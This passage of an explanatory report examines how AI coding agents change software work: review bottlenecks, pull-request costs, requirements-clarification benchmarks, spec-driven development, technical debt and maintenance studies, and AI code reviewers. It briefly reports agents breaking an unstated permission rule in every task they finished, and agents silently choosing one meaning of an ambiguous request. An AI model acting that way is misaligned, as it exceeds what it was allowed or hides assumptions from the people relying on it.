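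A recorded human review may also not be an independent check. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), summarising Duma and colleagues, notes that people in review discussions are often steering the agent rather than checking its code independently. If the agent is just a tool, the person who gave it the task is the author, and that person's approval is a self-review. By that standard, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that independent review has declined sharply. It also reports that agents' pull requests merge several times faster than people's, though the gap has been narrowing, and draw less discussion per line.

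Agents may not have caused all of this. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived, and compared them with 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. Awan attributes the change to wider trends in how people develop software, which could still include AI use that left no trace in the comparison group's pull requests.

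### Why both results can hold

A company can double its pull requests while hundreds of others finish only a little more work, because a pull request is an intermediate step. It doesn't benefit customers until it is merged and released, and one feature may take several. Chen and Stratton counted work that had reached the live product. He et al. counted pull requests, so their results don't show how much of the doubling reached customers.

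The firms also responded differently to the extra code. On average, those in Chen and Stratton's data moved people into reviewing, and reviewers asked for more changes and took longer. The company with the doubling target let more changes through with an automated review or a silent approval, so part of its speed came from loosening the review that slowed the other firms.

Some of the gap comes from who and what the researchers measured. The company had unlimited AI budgets, many new repositories and a public target, which He and colleagues regard as close to ideal conditions. Their figure of 1.46 also applies to developers who were using AI heavily by April 2026, while the firm-wide averages include people who never opened the tools.

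In a post on a preliminary version of Chen and Stratton's study, which covered 500 companies, Jellyfish, which supplied the data, suggested other reasons why output lagged. It argued that engineers may have spent the time they saved on testing or old technical debt, and that cautious companies may have used AI on minor bugs instead of important features. The extra testing and technical debt work would be a benefit that a count of resolved issues partly misses. Neither reason explains why the share of pull requests on which reviewers asked for changes doubled.

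Whether careful review of every change was worth the time remains in dispute. If the company that reduced its review really shipped twice as much without more failures, the slower firms are spending time on checks they could do without. The flat rate of reverts is weak evidence for that view, because developers may leave a change in place even if it is hard to maintain or slightly wrong for a few customers.

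### The cost of a pull request

For a rough estimate, suppose a developer costs $15,000 a month. At the company's figure of 21.2 pull requests a month, each costs about $708. In April 2026 the company also spent an average of $856 per developer on Claude Code, which brings the monthly total per developer to $15,856.

| Gain in pull requests | Pull requests per month | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
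| Before AI | 21.2 | $708 |
| 1.14 times (lowest estimate) | 24.2 | $656 |
| 1.46 times (main estimate) | 31.0 | $512 |
| 2.09 times (total rise) | 44.3 | $358 |

On the main estimate, a pull request costs 28% less, and a gain of 6% would be enough to pay for the model use. But the bill had been growing quickly from $42 a month in July 2025, and AI spending per pull request rose more than tenfold in nine months. The $856 also leaves out the company's other AI tools.

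The $15,000 covers the hours developers spend reviewing but not the cost of reviewing less carefully. The share of pull requests with a written human review fell by 18 percentage points, while the saving is about $195 per pull request. The whole saving would therefore disappear if the changes that missed a written review later cost the company an average of almost $1,100 more each ($195 ÷ 0.18), or about a day and a half of a developer's time. That average is high because most changes contain no serious defect, but a few expensive outages could reach it.

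The saving on finished work is smaller. Resolved issues rise by 13.7% in the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper. With that increase, a firm with the same number of staff and the same model bill of 6% of pay would cut its cost per resolved issue by 7%. With no increase, each resolved issue would cost 6% more than before.

### More changes or worse drafts

Review can slow down because reviewers get more changes or because each change takes more work to review. If there are more changes, adding reviewers or giving them more time would help. If each change takes more work because the drafts are worse, Chen and Stratton argue from their model that lasting relief has to come from better AI, according to Pipeline Mag.

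Together, the two causes also lengthen delays by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the reviewer who can read 10 changes a day has a chance r of sending a change back for another round each time they read it. Ignoring the time authors need for corrections, a change then spends an average of 1 / (capacity × (1 − r) − arrivals) days in review over all its rounds. With 6 new changes a day and r at 13%, that is 0.37 days. Raising arrivals by 23% makes it 0.76 days, and raising r to 25% instead makes it 0.67. Doing both makes it 8.3 days. Actual delays grew by about half, so reviewers must have had more slack than this or found extra time.

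The 49% rise in review time could come from more pull requests or from worse ones. In the simple queue, 23% more pull requests of the same quality would lengthen review time by that much if reviewers had been using about 59% of their capacity. The extra requests for changes are better evidence of worse drafts, because a long queue gives reviewers no reason to find more faults and the pull requests had not become larger. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, also found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. But reviewers may also have become stricter. A firm that demands senior approval for AI-generated code after an outage will see more requests for changes even if the code is as good as before.

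Evidence from inside the company that doubled its output is mixed. Researchers compared pull requests labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer from first human review to merge and got 9% more comments, but went through no more rounds of revision. The researchers see this as a sign of limited review capacity. However, both kinds of pull request had the same reviewers in the same month, so a long queue alone doesn't explain the difference. Reviewers may need more time to understand AI-written code, even when they don't ask for more corrections. The pull requests labelled as AI-written may also have been more complex.

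Data from 18 engineers at Jellyfish itself fit the volume explanation better. Those who used an AI reviewer called Bugbot doubled their pull requests and got 39% fewer requests for changes, but their median pull request took 17.8 hours to complete, compared with 5.5 hours for the others. Jellyfish attributes the wait to the same human reviewers having more changes to review. This is weak evidence because the group was small and the engineers chose whether to use the tool.

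Both causes are probably at work, and adding reviewers would not quickly fix even the part caused by volume. According to Woodruff, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews in the November data, while reviewers picked at random would have known it in 17.2% of cases. New reviewers first have to learn the code, often from the same people who are already overloaded, as new programmers do on Brooks's late project.

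Chen and Stratton also used their model to project output to 2031. Output rises 57.8% and then levels off if review stays as slow as it is now, but rises 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. Woodruff worries that such a gap will push managers to raise the threshold for automatic approval or set targets for merging quickly, which would shorten the measured time whether or not anyone understood the changes. At the company with the doubling target, the measured time fell in early 2026, but changes that people reviewed carefully still took longer than before the surge.

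## Deciding what to build

Requirements friction is the work of finding out, deciding and writing down what software should do, and of redoing anything built to the wrong requirements. A reviewer can check that the spreadsheet export does what the issue describes, but that doesn't establish whether the issue describes what customers want.

Deciding what to build is separate from coordinating the work. Someone working alone on a walking app for dog owners has no colleagues to inform or wait for, but can still spend a month on a feature that no dog owner wants. A payroll team may know from a new tax rule exactly what its software must calculate, but still need three departments to agree on a release date. Brooks counted deciding what to build as essential work.

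Some requirements are missing because the client knows them but hasn't stated them. A shop owner who has always refunded delivery charges may not think to mention it. One question is enough to uncover such a requirement, if somebody thinks to ask it.

Other requirements are undecided. The owner may never have considered delivery charges, or the finance manager and the head of customer service may want opposite things. They will still have to decide after they are asked.

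Other requirements can't be discovered until someone tries a feature. For example, nobody at a shop can know in advance whether customers will use an easy cancel button to reserve scarce goods while they look for a better price.

### One sentence, eight decisions

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a developer to "let customers cancel an order", and the developer passes that sentence to an agent that can read the shop's code. The request leaves at least eight questions open.

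| Open question | What the code shows | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose orders can a customer cancel? | Each order belongs to one account | The agent |
| How does the money go back? | A refund function for returned goods | The agent |
| What happens to the stock? | A function that puts returned goods back on sale | The agent |
| Until when can customers cancel? | Statuses such as "paid", "packed" and "sent" | The agent can only guess |
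| What if half the order has already left? | A separate record for each parcel | The agent can only guess |
| Can the customer reuse a discount code? | Each code works once | The agent can only guess |
| Does the shop refund the delivery charge? | How the shop calculates the charge | The owner |
| Who may override the time limit? | Staff roles such as "support" and "manager" | The owner |

An agent that finds the status "packed" may sensibly guess that cancelling should stop there, because unpacking a parcel is a nuisance, but the warehouse manager may know that staff unpack parcels every day. Questions about the delivery charge and the override are different, because the code would work equally well with any answer. Each answer gives away money or gives someone power over it, so the owner has to choose, and consumer law may limit the choice.

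Agents also sometimes miss information they could find in the code. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares what three coding agents had worked out before writing code with a checked list of what they needed to know. They did best on the intent and scope of a request. Codex covered only 42% of the points about what the data mean. Claude Code covered 80% of the points about where to make a change, 65% of those about how to make it, and 42% of those about constraints and checks. In the shop, an agent would quickly find the order page but might miss that an order can count as "paid" while the bank is still processing the payment.

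High-level decisions are harder still. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tests whether agents can find and repair flaws in 58 real design proposals for open-source projects, and grades them against the flaws that expert maintainers found. The best of 23 agents, which used Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.447 out of 1. Agents averaged 11% on flaws in scope, rationale and high-level design. One flaw resembles the override question. A proposal for Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, let each application decide how long it could hold scarce processors while waiting for more, although the project leaves such decisions to administrators. The scores probably understate the agents' ability somewhat, because agents get no credit for finding valid flaws that the maintainers didn't mention.

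### Removing details from a task

Researchers measure how much missing information matters by removing details from tasks with known solutions and running agents on what is left. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reduced 500 real GitHub issues to short summaries and let agents question a simulated user who had the full text. Making the agents ask questions raised their success by up to 74% over working from the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full issue, and the weaker Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The agents usually didn't ask questions unless they were told to.

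Later experiments let agents choose whether to ask questions. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, deleted one or two details from each task. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, put three to five gaps in each task, some of which were contradictions between two requirements. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, varied the kind of information they removed. Their 20,160 runs paired five models with four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with tools and context.

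| Experiment | All details | Details removed | Details removed, agent may ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, GPT-5.2, coding | 88% | 69% | 91% |
| Pu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5, coding | 96% | 79% | 79% |
| Trinh and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro, coding | 85% | 5% or less | 5% |
| Trinh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 69% | 5% or less | 9% |
| Huang and colleagues, goal missing | 76.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% (estimate) |
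| Huang and colleagues, rule missing | 76.5% | 0% | 3.2% (estimate) |

The figures from Pu and colleagues and from Trinh and colleagues count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 81% of its attempts and Sonnet 4.5 in 11%, which probably explains why only GPT-5.2 gained. GPT-5.2's score of 91% is higher than its score with all details because the altered tasks were a slightly different mix from the originals.

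The much lower scores in Trinh and colleagues' experiment are largely due to its design, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. Opus 4.6 resolved 35% of the gaps in the coding tasks. If it had an independent 35% chance with each gap, it would resolve all four gaps in a typical task less than 2% of the time. A request like the shop's, with several open decisions, has the same difficulty. But Trinh and colleagues chose gaps that nobody could guess, and real gaps are often easier. In 35 of Pu and colleagues' 100 altered coding tasks, agents reliably filled in the missing detail. Models also seem able to learn when to ask, since a smaller model that Trinh and colleagues trained to do this asked better questions and solved more tasks.

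When Huang and colleagues left out a rule about what the agent was allowed to do, agents finished as many tasks as before but broke the rule in every task they finished. Agents can't be expected to follow a rule they haven't been given, and the test environment included tools that made it easy to break. The same could happen with the shop's override. If nobody mentions that only managers may cancel a packed order, the agent may add a button for all support staff, and the feature will pass its tests.

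Asking questions would have helped the agents little there. Huang and colleagues didn't answer the agents' questions, but estimated the benefit of asking by assuming that any run in which an agent asked would have gone as well as one with full details. Even under that generous assumption, success with a missing rule rose only to 3.2%, because the agents rarely saw a reason to ask.

The most common failure in single-turn tests, according to *ClarEval* (2026), is to pick one meaning of an ambiguous request without saying so, such as taking "clean up" a dataset to mean deleting every incomplete row. One way to generate clarifying questions is to have a model write several solutions and ask about the points where they differ. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), this method raised an older, small model's success rate from 36% to 51% after about four rounds of questions.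 But if all the solutions share a wrong assumption, the method produces no question about it.

The timing of an agent's questions also matters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, found that a question about the goal lost nearly all its value once an agent had done a tenth of the work, while a question about inputs stayed useful until about halfway. After that, asking was worse than never asking. A developer who starts an asynchronous agent and then goes into a two-hour meeting may therefore see its most important question too late.

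The three experiments in the table and *Ambig-SWE* measure how well agents deal with unstated requirements when the answer already exists. If the shop's owner hasn't decided about delivery charges, the agent can ask a perfect question and still have to wait while the owner talks to the finance manager.

### What unclear requirements cost

Evidence on how much time teams lose to unclear requirements is thin, and much of it comes from surveys. In a survey published in 2017, which *SLR-Eval* cites, 109 of 228 companies ranked incomplete or hidden requirements among their five most important requirements problems. That suggests the problem is common but doesn't show how much time teams lose to it. The Turkish survey's figure of 12% of effort for requirements also leaves out much of this time, since teams that rebuild a feature probably record the work as development.

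Berry's *True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming* lists several older estimates of the cost of fixing a requirements error at different stages. In one from 1981, an error that costs 1 unit to fix while people are still writing requirements costs 5 during design, 10 during coding and 50 during testing. In one from 2003, the corresponding figures for the later stages are 3, 7 and 51. These estimates date from a time when people rewrote code by hand. Agents may reduce the cost of correcting a mistake before release, but they can't recover refunds the shop has already paid under the wrong rule.

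A 2018 study of distributed systems, cited in *SLR-Eval*, found that failures caused by design flaws took an average of 205 days to resolve, compared with 81 days for those caused by implementation mistakes. The study covered one specialised type of failure and measured calendar time, which includes waiting.

Recent surveys differ on where the difficulty now lies. In a study of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, also cited in *SLR-Eval*, participants reported the smallest gains from AI in design and planning. But InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that a survey for Undo, which sells tools for finding the causes of software failures, found the new bottleneck to be debugging, understanding code and maintenance. Neither survey shows that teams spend more hours on requirements than before.

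### Writing the specification first

Many developers now try to settle requirements in writing before an agent starts. In spec-driven development, the developer and the agent first write a specification of what the software should do, usually followed by a plan and a list of tasks. For the shop, the specification might state that customers can cancel an order until the warehouse marks it as packed, after which only managers can. Some teams use the specification for only one task, while others update it as the feature changes. In the most ambitious version that *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* describes, people edit only the specification, never the code.

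*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 practitioners, Reddit discussions and 266 active repositories. Most participants said that agents worked more reliably from a specification, but couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. Planning took more time and tokens. One team on Reddit found that working from specifications used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long, and the team couldn't show that the code was better. Developers mostly used the method for larger new features.

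Agents wrote most of the drafts, and most people using these tools read specifications only in part, which weakens the case for the method. If an agent drafts a rule about delivery charges and the owner never reads it, the rule is still a guess. In the repositories, 98% of specification files had a single recorded author, though people may have discussed them elsewhere. In a few organisations where product managers and other colleagues also read the specifications, participants said the documents replaced some communication.

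Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit of a specification may come from making developers state their goals before they delegate. They propose testing this by comparing developers who give the agent a specification, developers who write one but withhold it, and developers who write none. If withholding the specification made little difference, a few minutes of thought might work as well as a long document.

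The quality of a specification may matter more than having one. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) scored the specifications of 114 open-source projects against a requirements standard. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits in the third of projects with the best specifications, compared with 20.4% in the lowest third. But the better-documented projects also had a median of 12.5 contributors, against 3 in the lowest third, so specification quality was not the only difference between the groups. Results for bugs relative to the amount of code were mixed.

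A written specification can also be wrong. *The Rise of Spec Driven Development* (2026) describes a small library that its creator published as a text specification and a set of tests, with no code. The specification called for rounding up in several situations where three of the tests rounded down. An agent can notice such a contradiction, but someone has to decide whether the specification or the tests are right.

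### Trying it out instead

A prototype can replace part of the specification, as with the invoicing company's two spreadsheet layouts. Some of the practitioners that Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues interviewed began with a prototype when they had only a vague idea.

*Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 50 web projects. Six models each built every site twice, once in a single attempt from a full specification and once in three rounds from a short, vague request, with a simulated user giving feedback on the working site between rounds. After the first round, the sites built from vague requests scored 9 to 18 points lower than those built from full specifications. After the third, they scored higher for all six models, by 8.7 to 26.6 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 89% from the vague requests and 68% from the specifications. With Claude Code, three rounds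 took about an hour per project on average.

The comparison gives feedback an advantage, because the model had three attempts from the vague request and only one from the specification. The simulated user also based its comments on tests derived from the full requirements, so its goals were fixed from the start. The experiment therefore shows that feedback on a working version can make up for a poor initial description, but not that a prototype helps an undecided client.

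Prototypes can still help the shop discover requirements if real customers try them. Suppose an agent builds a trial version of the cancel page in 2 hours, where a developer would need 12, and showing all the versions to customers takes 4 hours. Three versions then take 10 hours instead of 40. If launching a feature nobody wants would waste 100 hours, the trial is worthwhile if it has at least a one-in-ten chance of preventing that, down from four in ten when a developer builds the versions. Faster coding also reduces the time wasted on an unwanted feature. If that falls to 80 hours, the trial needs a one-in-eight chance.

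A growing share of new apps in the app stores attracts almost no users. If cheap trials were already helping developers learn what people want, that share should be shrinking. This is evidence that cheaper building is not enough to teach developers what people want, since they can publish a first version without asking anyone to try it. It is weaker evidence about the shop, whose owner can watch existing customers use a trial page. Store counts also omit prototypes that developers dropped before publishing, including any they dropped because a trial showed the idea was bad.

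## Costs that appear after code is merged

The invoicing company's spreadsheet feature takes 85 hours to build and release, then 15 hours to maintain in its first year. If maintenance stays at 15 hours a year, it will total 90 hours after six years, more than the feature took to build and release. Over ten years the feature will take 235 hours. Writing the original code takes 30 of those hours, so a tool that eliminated that work would save 13% of the ten-year total, compared with 30% of the total through the first year.

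The hours are invented, but long-lived software often follows this pattern. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) note in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* that development often costs little compared with maintenance. People change working software to fix faults, improve it, or adapt it when something around it changes, such as a tax form or a web browser. Each change starts with reading the existing code, so hard-to-read code costs more for as long as the company keeps it.

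### When a saving runs out

Suppose an AI tool cuts the time to write a feature from 30 hours to 10, but the code is harder to work on, and upkeep rises from 15 hours a year to 20. After four years, the extra upkeep has used up the 20 hours saved. A company that drops the feature after two years still saves 10 hours, but one that keeps it for ten years ends up 30 hours worse off.

If the company values an hour next year at about 10% less than an hour today, the saving lasts somewhat longer, and the extra upkeep takes a little over five years to cancel it. A trial page that lasts a month keeps nearly all of its saving.

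So the lifetime cost of software depends on how much AI changes the hours spent on upkeep each year. Nobody has yet tracked those hours over several years for code written by agents, which became common only in 2025. Researchers have measured warning signs instead.

### Debt, churn and lost understanding

Technical debt means shortcuts in code that make later changes slower and riskier. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison with borrowing in 1992. For example, a developer might save an hour by copying the rule about who may see an invoice into the export code instead of calling the shared version. Whenever the rule changes, someone then has to change it in two places and may forget one of them. The extra work is the interest on the loan, and cleaning up the code repays the loan.

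Churn is the share of code that someone rewrites or deletes soon after it is written. If a developer merges 100 lines and colleagues replace 30 of them within a month, churn is 30%. High churn may mean that faults got past review, or that people are trying things out. With an agent, rewriting takes little typing, but someone still has to review the new version.

A team can also end up owning code that nobody on it can explain. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team that added features quickly until the eighth week, when simple changes began to break things in unexpected places. Nobody could say why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together, which was a deeper problem than the messy code the students blamed.

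Storey uses "cognitive debt" for a team's loss of shared understanding, and "intent debt" for a missing record of goals, limits and reasons. Developers who write code by hand, even badly, have to work out roughly how it behaves, but they can accept an agent's code without doing so. Storey therefore thinks AI could reduce technical debt, by tidying code and writing tests, while the other two grow. Suppose an accountant asks for an export that leaves out cancelled invoices more than a year old, and an agent writes clean code for it. If nobody records the reason for the omission, a later developer may mistake it for a bug and add the invoices back.

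Warning signs include changes with surprising results, newcomers who take a long time to settle in, and code that only one person is willing to change. Storey bases this argument on teaching experience and related research, and doesn't estimate how many hours teams lose to the problem.

### Traces in open-source code

The study *Speed at the Cost of Quality* is the best-known evidence that AI coding tools create technical debt. The researchers compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that showed no sign of using it. They treated the first appearance of a Cursor settings file in a project as the date of adoption. Each month they ran SonarQube, a program that scans code for known problem patterns.

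In the first month after adoption, commits rose 55%, and projects added three to five times as many lines as expected. Both gains disappeared by the third month, but the changes in the code lasted. SonarQube gave 30% more warnings on average after adoption, and its score for how hard the code is to follow was 42% higher. The share of duplicated lines did not change significantly.

Much of this increase came from having more code. In a second analysis that held code size constant, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by only 9%. A project that grew as fast without Cursor would probably have had about as many warnings.

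The second analysis also suggested that debt slows later work. Doubling a project's complexity cut the lines it added the following month by about 65%, and doubling its warnings cut them by about 50%. But debt can't fully explain why the early speed disappeared, because complexity would have had to rise about threefold, or warnings about fivefold, to cancel Cursor's benefit. The researchers think many developers grew frustrated and stopped using the tool. Projects were still faster in months when developers edited their Cursor settings, although they probably edit settings more in busy months.

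Cursor was an early synchronous agent, and the models it used then are now well out of date. Volunteers can also drop a tool more easily than employees can.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,579 commits from 6,299 public projects. Every commit had a label naming Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin, and many were made by agents. The researchers ran code checkers on the files before and after each commit. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, for a total of 484,366 problems. Of these, 89% were code smells, patterns such as unused variables or error handling that hides errors, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. Another 6% were mistakes that could make a program fail, and 5% were possible security weaknesses.

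The AI commits also fixed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced. They did worse on serious problems, introducing more correctness mistakes than they fixed and about one and a half times as many security issues as they fixed. The correctness mistakes came from only 1,650 commits, about 0.5% of the total.

Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the problems they could trace were still in the latest version of the code. The share was about the same for problems more than nine months old (22.8%) as for those less than three months old (21.3%). Developers seem to fix most problems early and leave the rest alone, since steady cleanup should leave fewer of the old ones. However, the older commits also came from older tools, which could affect the comparison.

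The study doesn't compare AI code with code written by people, who also leave code smells in place for years. The researchers decided against a comparison because many commits without an AI label probably contain AI code. When they checked a sample by hand, about 86% of the reported problems were real. Code checkers can't detect poor overall design, so the count leaves out some of the most expensive technical debt.

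There is less evidence on churn. He and colleagues cite research finding that code written by agents churns more, but at the company they studied, the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones stayed flat. That company's code grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million between 2024 and 2026, partly because of hiring. Even if AI code costs no more per line to maintain than other code, the company now has over 60% more lines to maintain.

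### Who does the repairs

Xu and colleagues studied the earliest version of Copilot, which offered only autocomplete. In June 2021 GitHub released it as a preview to a limited group, probably mostly Microsoft and GitHub employees. The preview supported five programming languages. The researchers compared 1,660 open-source projects owned by Microsoft and written mainly in those languages with 1,095 written in others, such as Java and C#. The data run from a year before the preview to a year after.

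Projects in the supported languages received more code, and their pull requests needed 2.4% more rework, measured by commits added after submission. Xu and colleagues also followed 1,699 contributors. The core developers, the most active quarter before the preview, reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits of their own. The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits. The researchers conclude that maintenance is falling on a shrinking group of experts.

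The evidence for extra reviewing is stronger than the evidence for extra technical debt. The 2.4% increase in rework is small, and the rework happened before merging, so it shows reviewers catching problems. The extra reviewing probably doesn't explain the whole drop in commits. If time per review and per commit stayed the same, it could do so only if core developers had been spending about three times as long reviewing as coding. The researchers also couldn't see who used Copilot, so anything else that affected Python projects but not Java ones in those months would look like an effect of the tool.

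Some of the new work for experts involves no merged code. Xu and colleagues mention cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. In January 2026 its maintainers stopped paying for reports of security flaws because AI-generated reports had been taking up their time without useful findings.

### Can someone else change the code?

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, tested code maintenance directly in a preregistered experiment. In late 2024, 76 participants added a feature to a small Java web application, about half of them with AI. The researchers then randomly assigned the resulting code to other developers, who had to extend the feature without AI and didn't know who had written it. In all, 151 people finished one of the two tasks, 95% of them professional developers.

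AI cut the median time for the original feature by 31%. Developers who later worked on the code took a median of 136 minutes if it was written with AI and 173 minutes if it wasn't. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56; 95% interval from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with the AI-assisted code). Scores for code quality and test coverage didn't differ significantly either.

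The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. The researchers planned for 128 people in the second stage but got 75, which gave them about a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. Nearly half of all participants did the work in several sittings, so many of the task times are their own estimates.

Borg and colleagues also estimated how the time needed to change code differs when the person who wrote it uses AI habitually. Their best estimate was 13% less time, and the upper end of the interval was 33% more. The invented example, where upkeep rises by a third, or 5 hours a year, is therefore about the worst case their data allow for.

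This result covers one change to a small program, made soon after the program was written. Over many changes, technical debt builds up and developers forget the reasons for earlier decisions, which a two-hour task can't show. Participants mostly used Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and none handed the whole task to an autonomous agent.

### Failures in live use

DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys software teams about throughput, meaning how quickly and how often they release changes, and stability, meaning how rarely releases fail or need unplanned repairs. According to TechTarget, the 2024 survey linked a 25% increase in AI adoption to 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability.

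DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 people between mid-June and late July 2025 for Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development*. AI adoption was now associated with higher throughput, but still with lower stability. DORA had changed some of its measures since the previous survey, so the two years' results aren't strictly comparable. The survey covered every kind of AI tool and didn't separate agents from the rest.

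Google Cloud (2025) explains the result by arguing that faster development exposes weaknesses later in the process. Teams with strong automated tests and quick feedback gain, while those with slow processes and tightly connected systems gain little. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that throughput tends to improve before stability does. The survey can't confirm either explanation because it relies on self-reports and teams chose how much AI to use.

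In the model from DORA's May 2026 report on the return from AI, the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6%, according to the blogger 7ynk3r (2026) in *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*. A team that releases 100 changes a month would have 5 failures at the old rate. If AI let it release 150 changes and 6% failed, it would have 9, mostly because it released more. If each failure takes 20 hours to repair, the extra percentage point adds only 12 minutes of repair work to the average change. The higher failure rate would cancel a large saving only if failures were much more expensive, as in long outages.

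7ynk3r also quotes a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a nearly 60% rise in monthly incidents. These figures can describe the same teams only if those teams were merging fewer than half as many pull requests as before. That would contradict the higher throughput, so the figures probably come from different data.

The report forecasts that productivity will dip for one to three months after adoption and then climb, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). The Cursor study found the opposite pattern in open-source projects, where the gains came first and then disappeared. Companies that train people and change how they work may start more slowly than a volunteer trying a new editor.

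| Study | Tools measured | Main sign of later cost |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Autocomplete, 2021–22 | 2.4% more rework before merging; core developers review 6.5% more |
| Borg and colleagues | Mostly autocomplete and chat, late 2024 | No detectable difference in the time to change the code |
| *Speed at the Cost of Quality* | Early synchronous agent, 2024–25 | Complexity up 42%, or 9% with code size held constant |
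| Liu and colleagues | Five tools, including agents, up to early 2026 | 22.7% of the problems introduced still present |
| Google | All AI tools, mid-2025 | Lower stability |

The most rigorous test of maintenance in the table covers older tools, and the study of the newest agents does not compare them with anything.

### Whether agents can do the upkeep

The four-year calculation assumes that AI writes the code and people maintain it. Agents can also fix bugs, write tests and rewrite old code. If they cut the time for upkeep by a quarter, upkeep of the harder code would fall from 20 hours a year to 15, the same as before the company had AI.

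However, the agents would also help maintain handwritten code, which would then take 11.25 hours a year instead of 15. The AI-written feature would still take 3.75 hours a year more, which would use up the 20-hour saving in about five years and four months. Faster maintenance therefore delays the break-even point but does not remove it, unless agents handle difficult code as easily as clean code.

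Quick rewrites could remove the extra upkeep. If an agent and a reviewer can replace the export code in 10 hours and cut upkeep from 20 hours a year to 15, the time saved will equal the time spent after two years. Storey also suggests that a team have an agent reimplement a feature to rebuild the team's understanding.

There is some evidence that agents can do this work. The AI commits that Liu and colleagues examined removed slightly more code smells than they added, so agents can handle simple, repetitive cleaning. The extra bug fixes at the company with the doubling target could mean that agents were clearing a backlog or that there were more bugs to fix. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify responded to the extra changes by revising its testing, its ability to undo releases and its automated maintenance. This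 shows that one company is automating upkeep, but not whether its upkeep costs fell.

Agents probably help most by writing tests, because a good test makes every later change safer. A machine-checked proof, where an agent can write one, rules out whole classes of fault. Both depend on a correct description of what the code should do. If an agent misunderstands a rule and then writes both the code and its tests, the tests will pass even though the code is wrong.

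Poor records also make agents less useful for upkeep. Storey's signs of this include agents that need long clarification, use more tokens than expected, or return a technically correct change that doesn't do what was intended. An agent could rewrite the invoicing export in an afternoon, but if nobody wrote down why it leaves out old cancelled invoices, the agent can't tell whether to keep leaving them out, and the accountant who asked for this may have left.

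## Agents that take on the steps beyond coding

The coordination argument assumes that AI mainly speeds up writing code. One reply is that AI will take over the later steps as well. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports that most people at the leading labs now code entirely through AI and increasingly use it to write tests and check the code. On this view, the steps AI hasn't yet taken over limit how fast software gets built, and those steps keep changing.

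In the invoicing example, authoring, review and testing take 58 of the 100 hours. If agents did all three, 42 hours would remain and the job would go 2.4 times as fast. But if a colleague still reads every change and a tester repeats every test, 70 hours remain, the same as if agents only wrote the code. The reply therefore depends on evidence that agents check work well enough for people to stop repeating the checks.

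Whether replacing a colleague's review with an AI's saves time depends on how long the missed defects take to fix. Suppose the colleague's review takes 8 hours, and in every 50 changes the AI misses one serious defect that the colleague would have caught. If the average defect takes 200 hours to fix, dropping the colleague's review saves 8 hours per change and adds an average of 4 hours of repairs. If it takes 1,000 hours, as a leak of customers' invoices might, dropping the review adds an average of 20 hours of repairs per change.

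### What AI reviewers catch

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong and colleagues examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. Agents started 56% of the conversations. When reviewers suggested replacement code, developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 suggestions from agents and 56.5% of the 25,673 from people.

Developers adopted a much smaller share of agents' suggestions than of people's, but the totals were similar, at about 14,600 from agents and 14,500 from people. If dismissing each of the agents' other 73,000 suggestions takes a minute, developers spend about five minutes sorting for each useful one, far less than an hour of a colleague's reading. But this only works while people keep reading the suggestions, and a reviewer who is wrong or irrelevant five times out of six is easy to ignore. The agents' adopted suggestions also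 increased the size and complexity of the code more than people's did.

Adoption rates don't show what the reviewers missed. A company deciding whether to drop human review needs to know how many serious defects an agent would let through, and measuring that requires a set of code changes with known defects.

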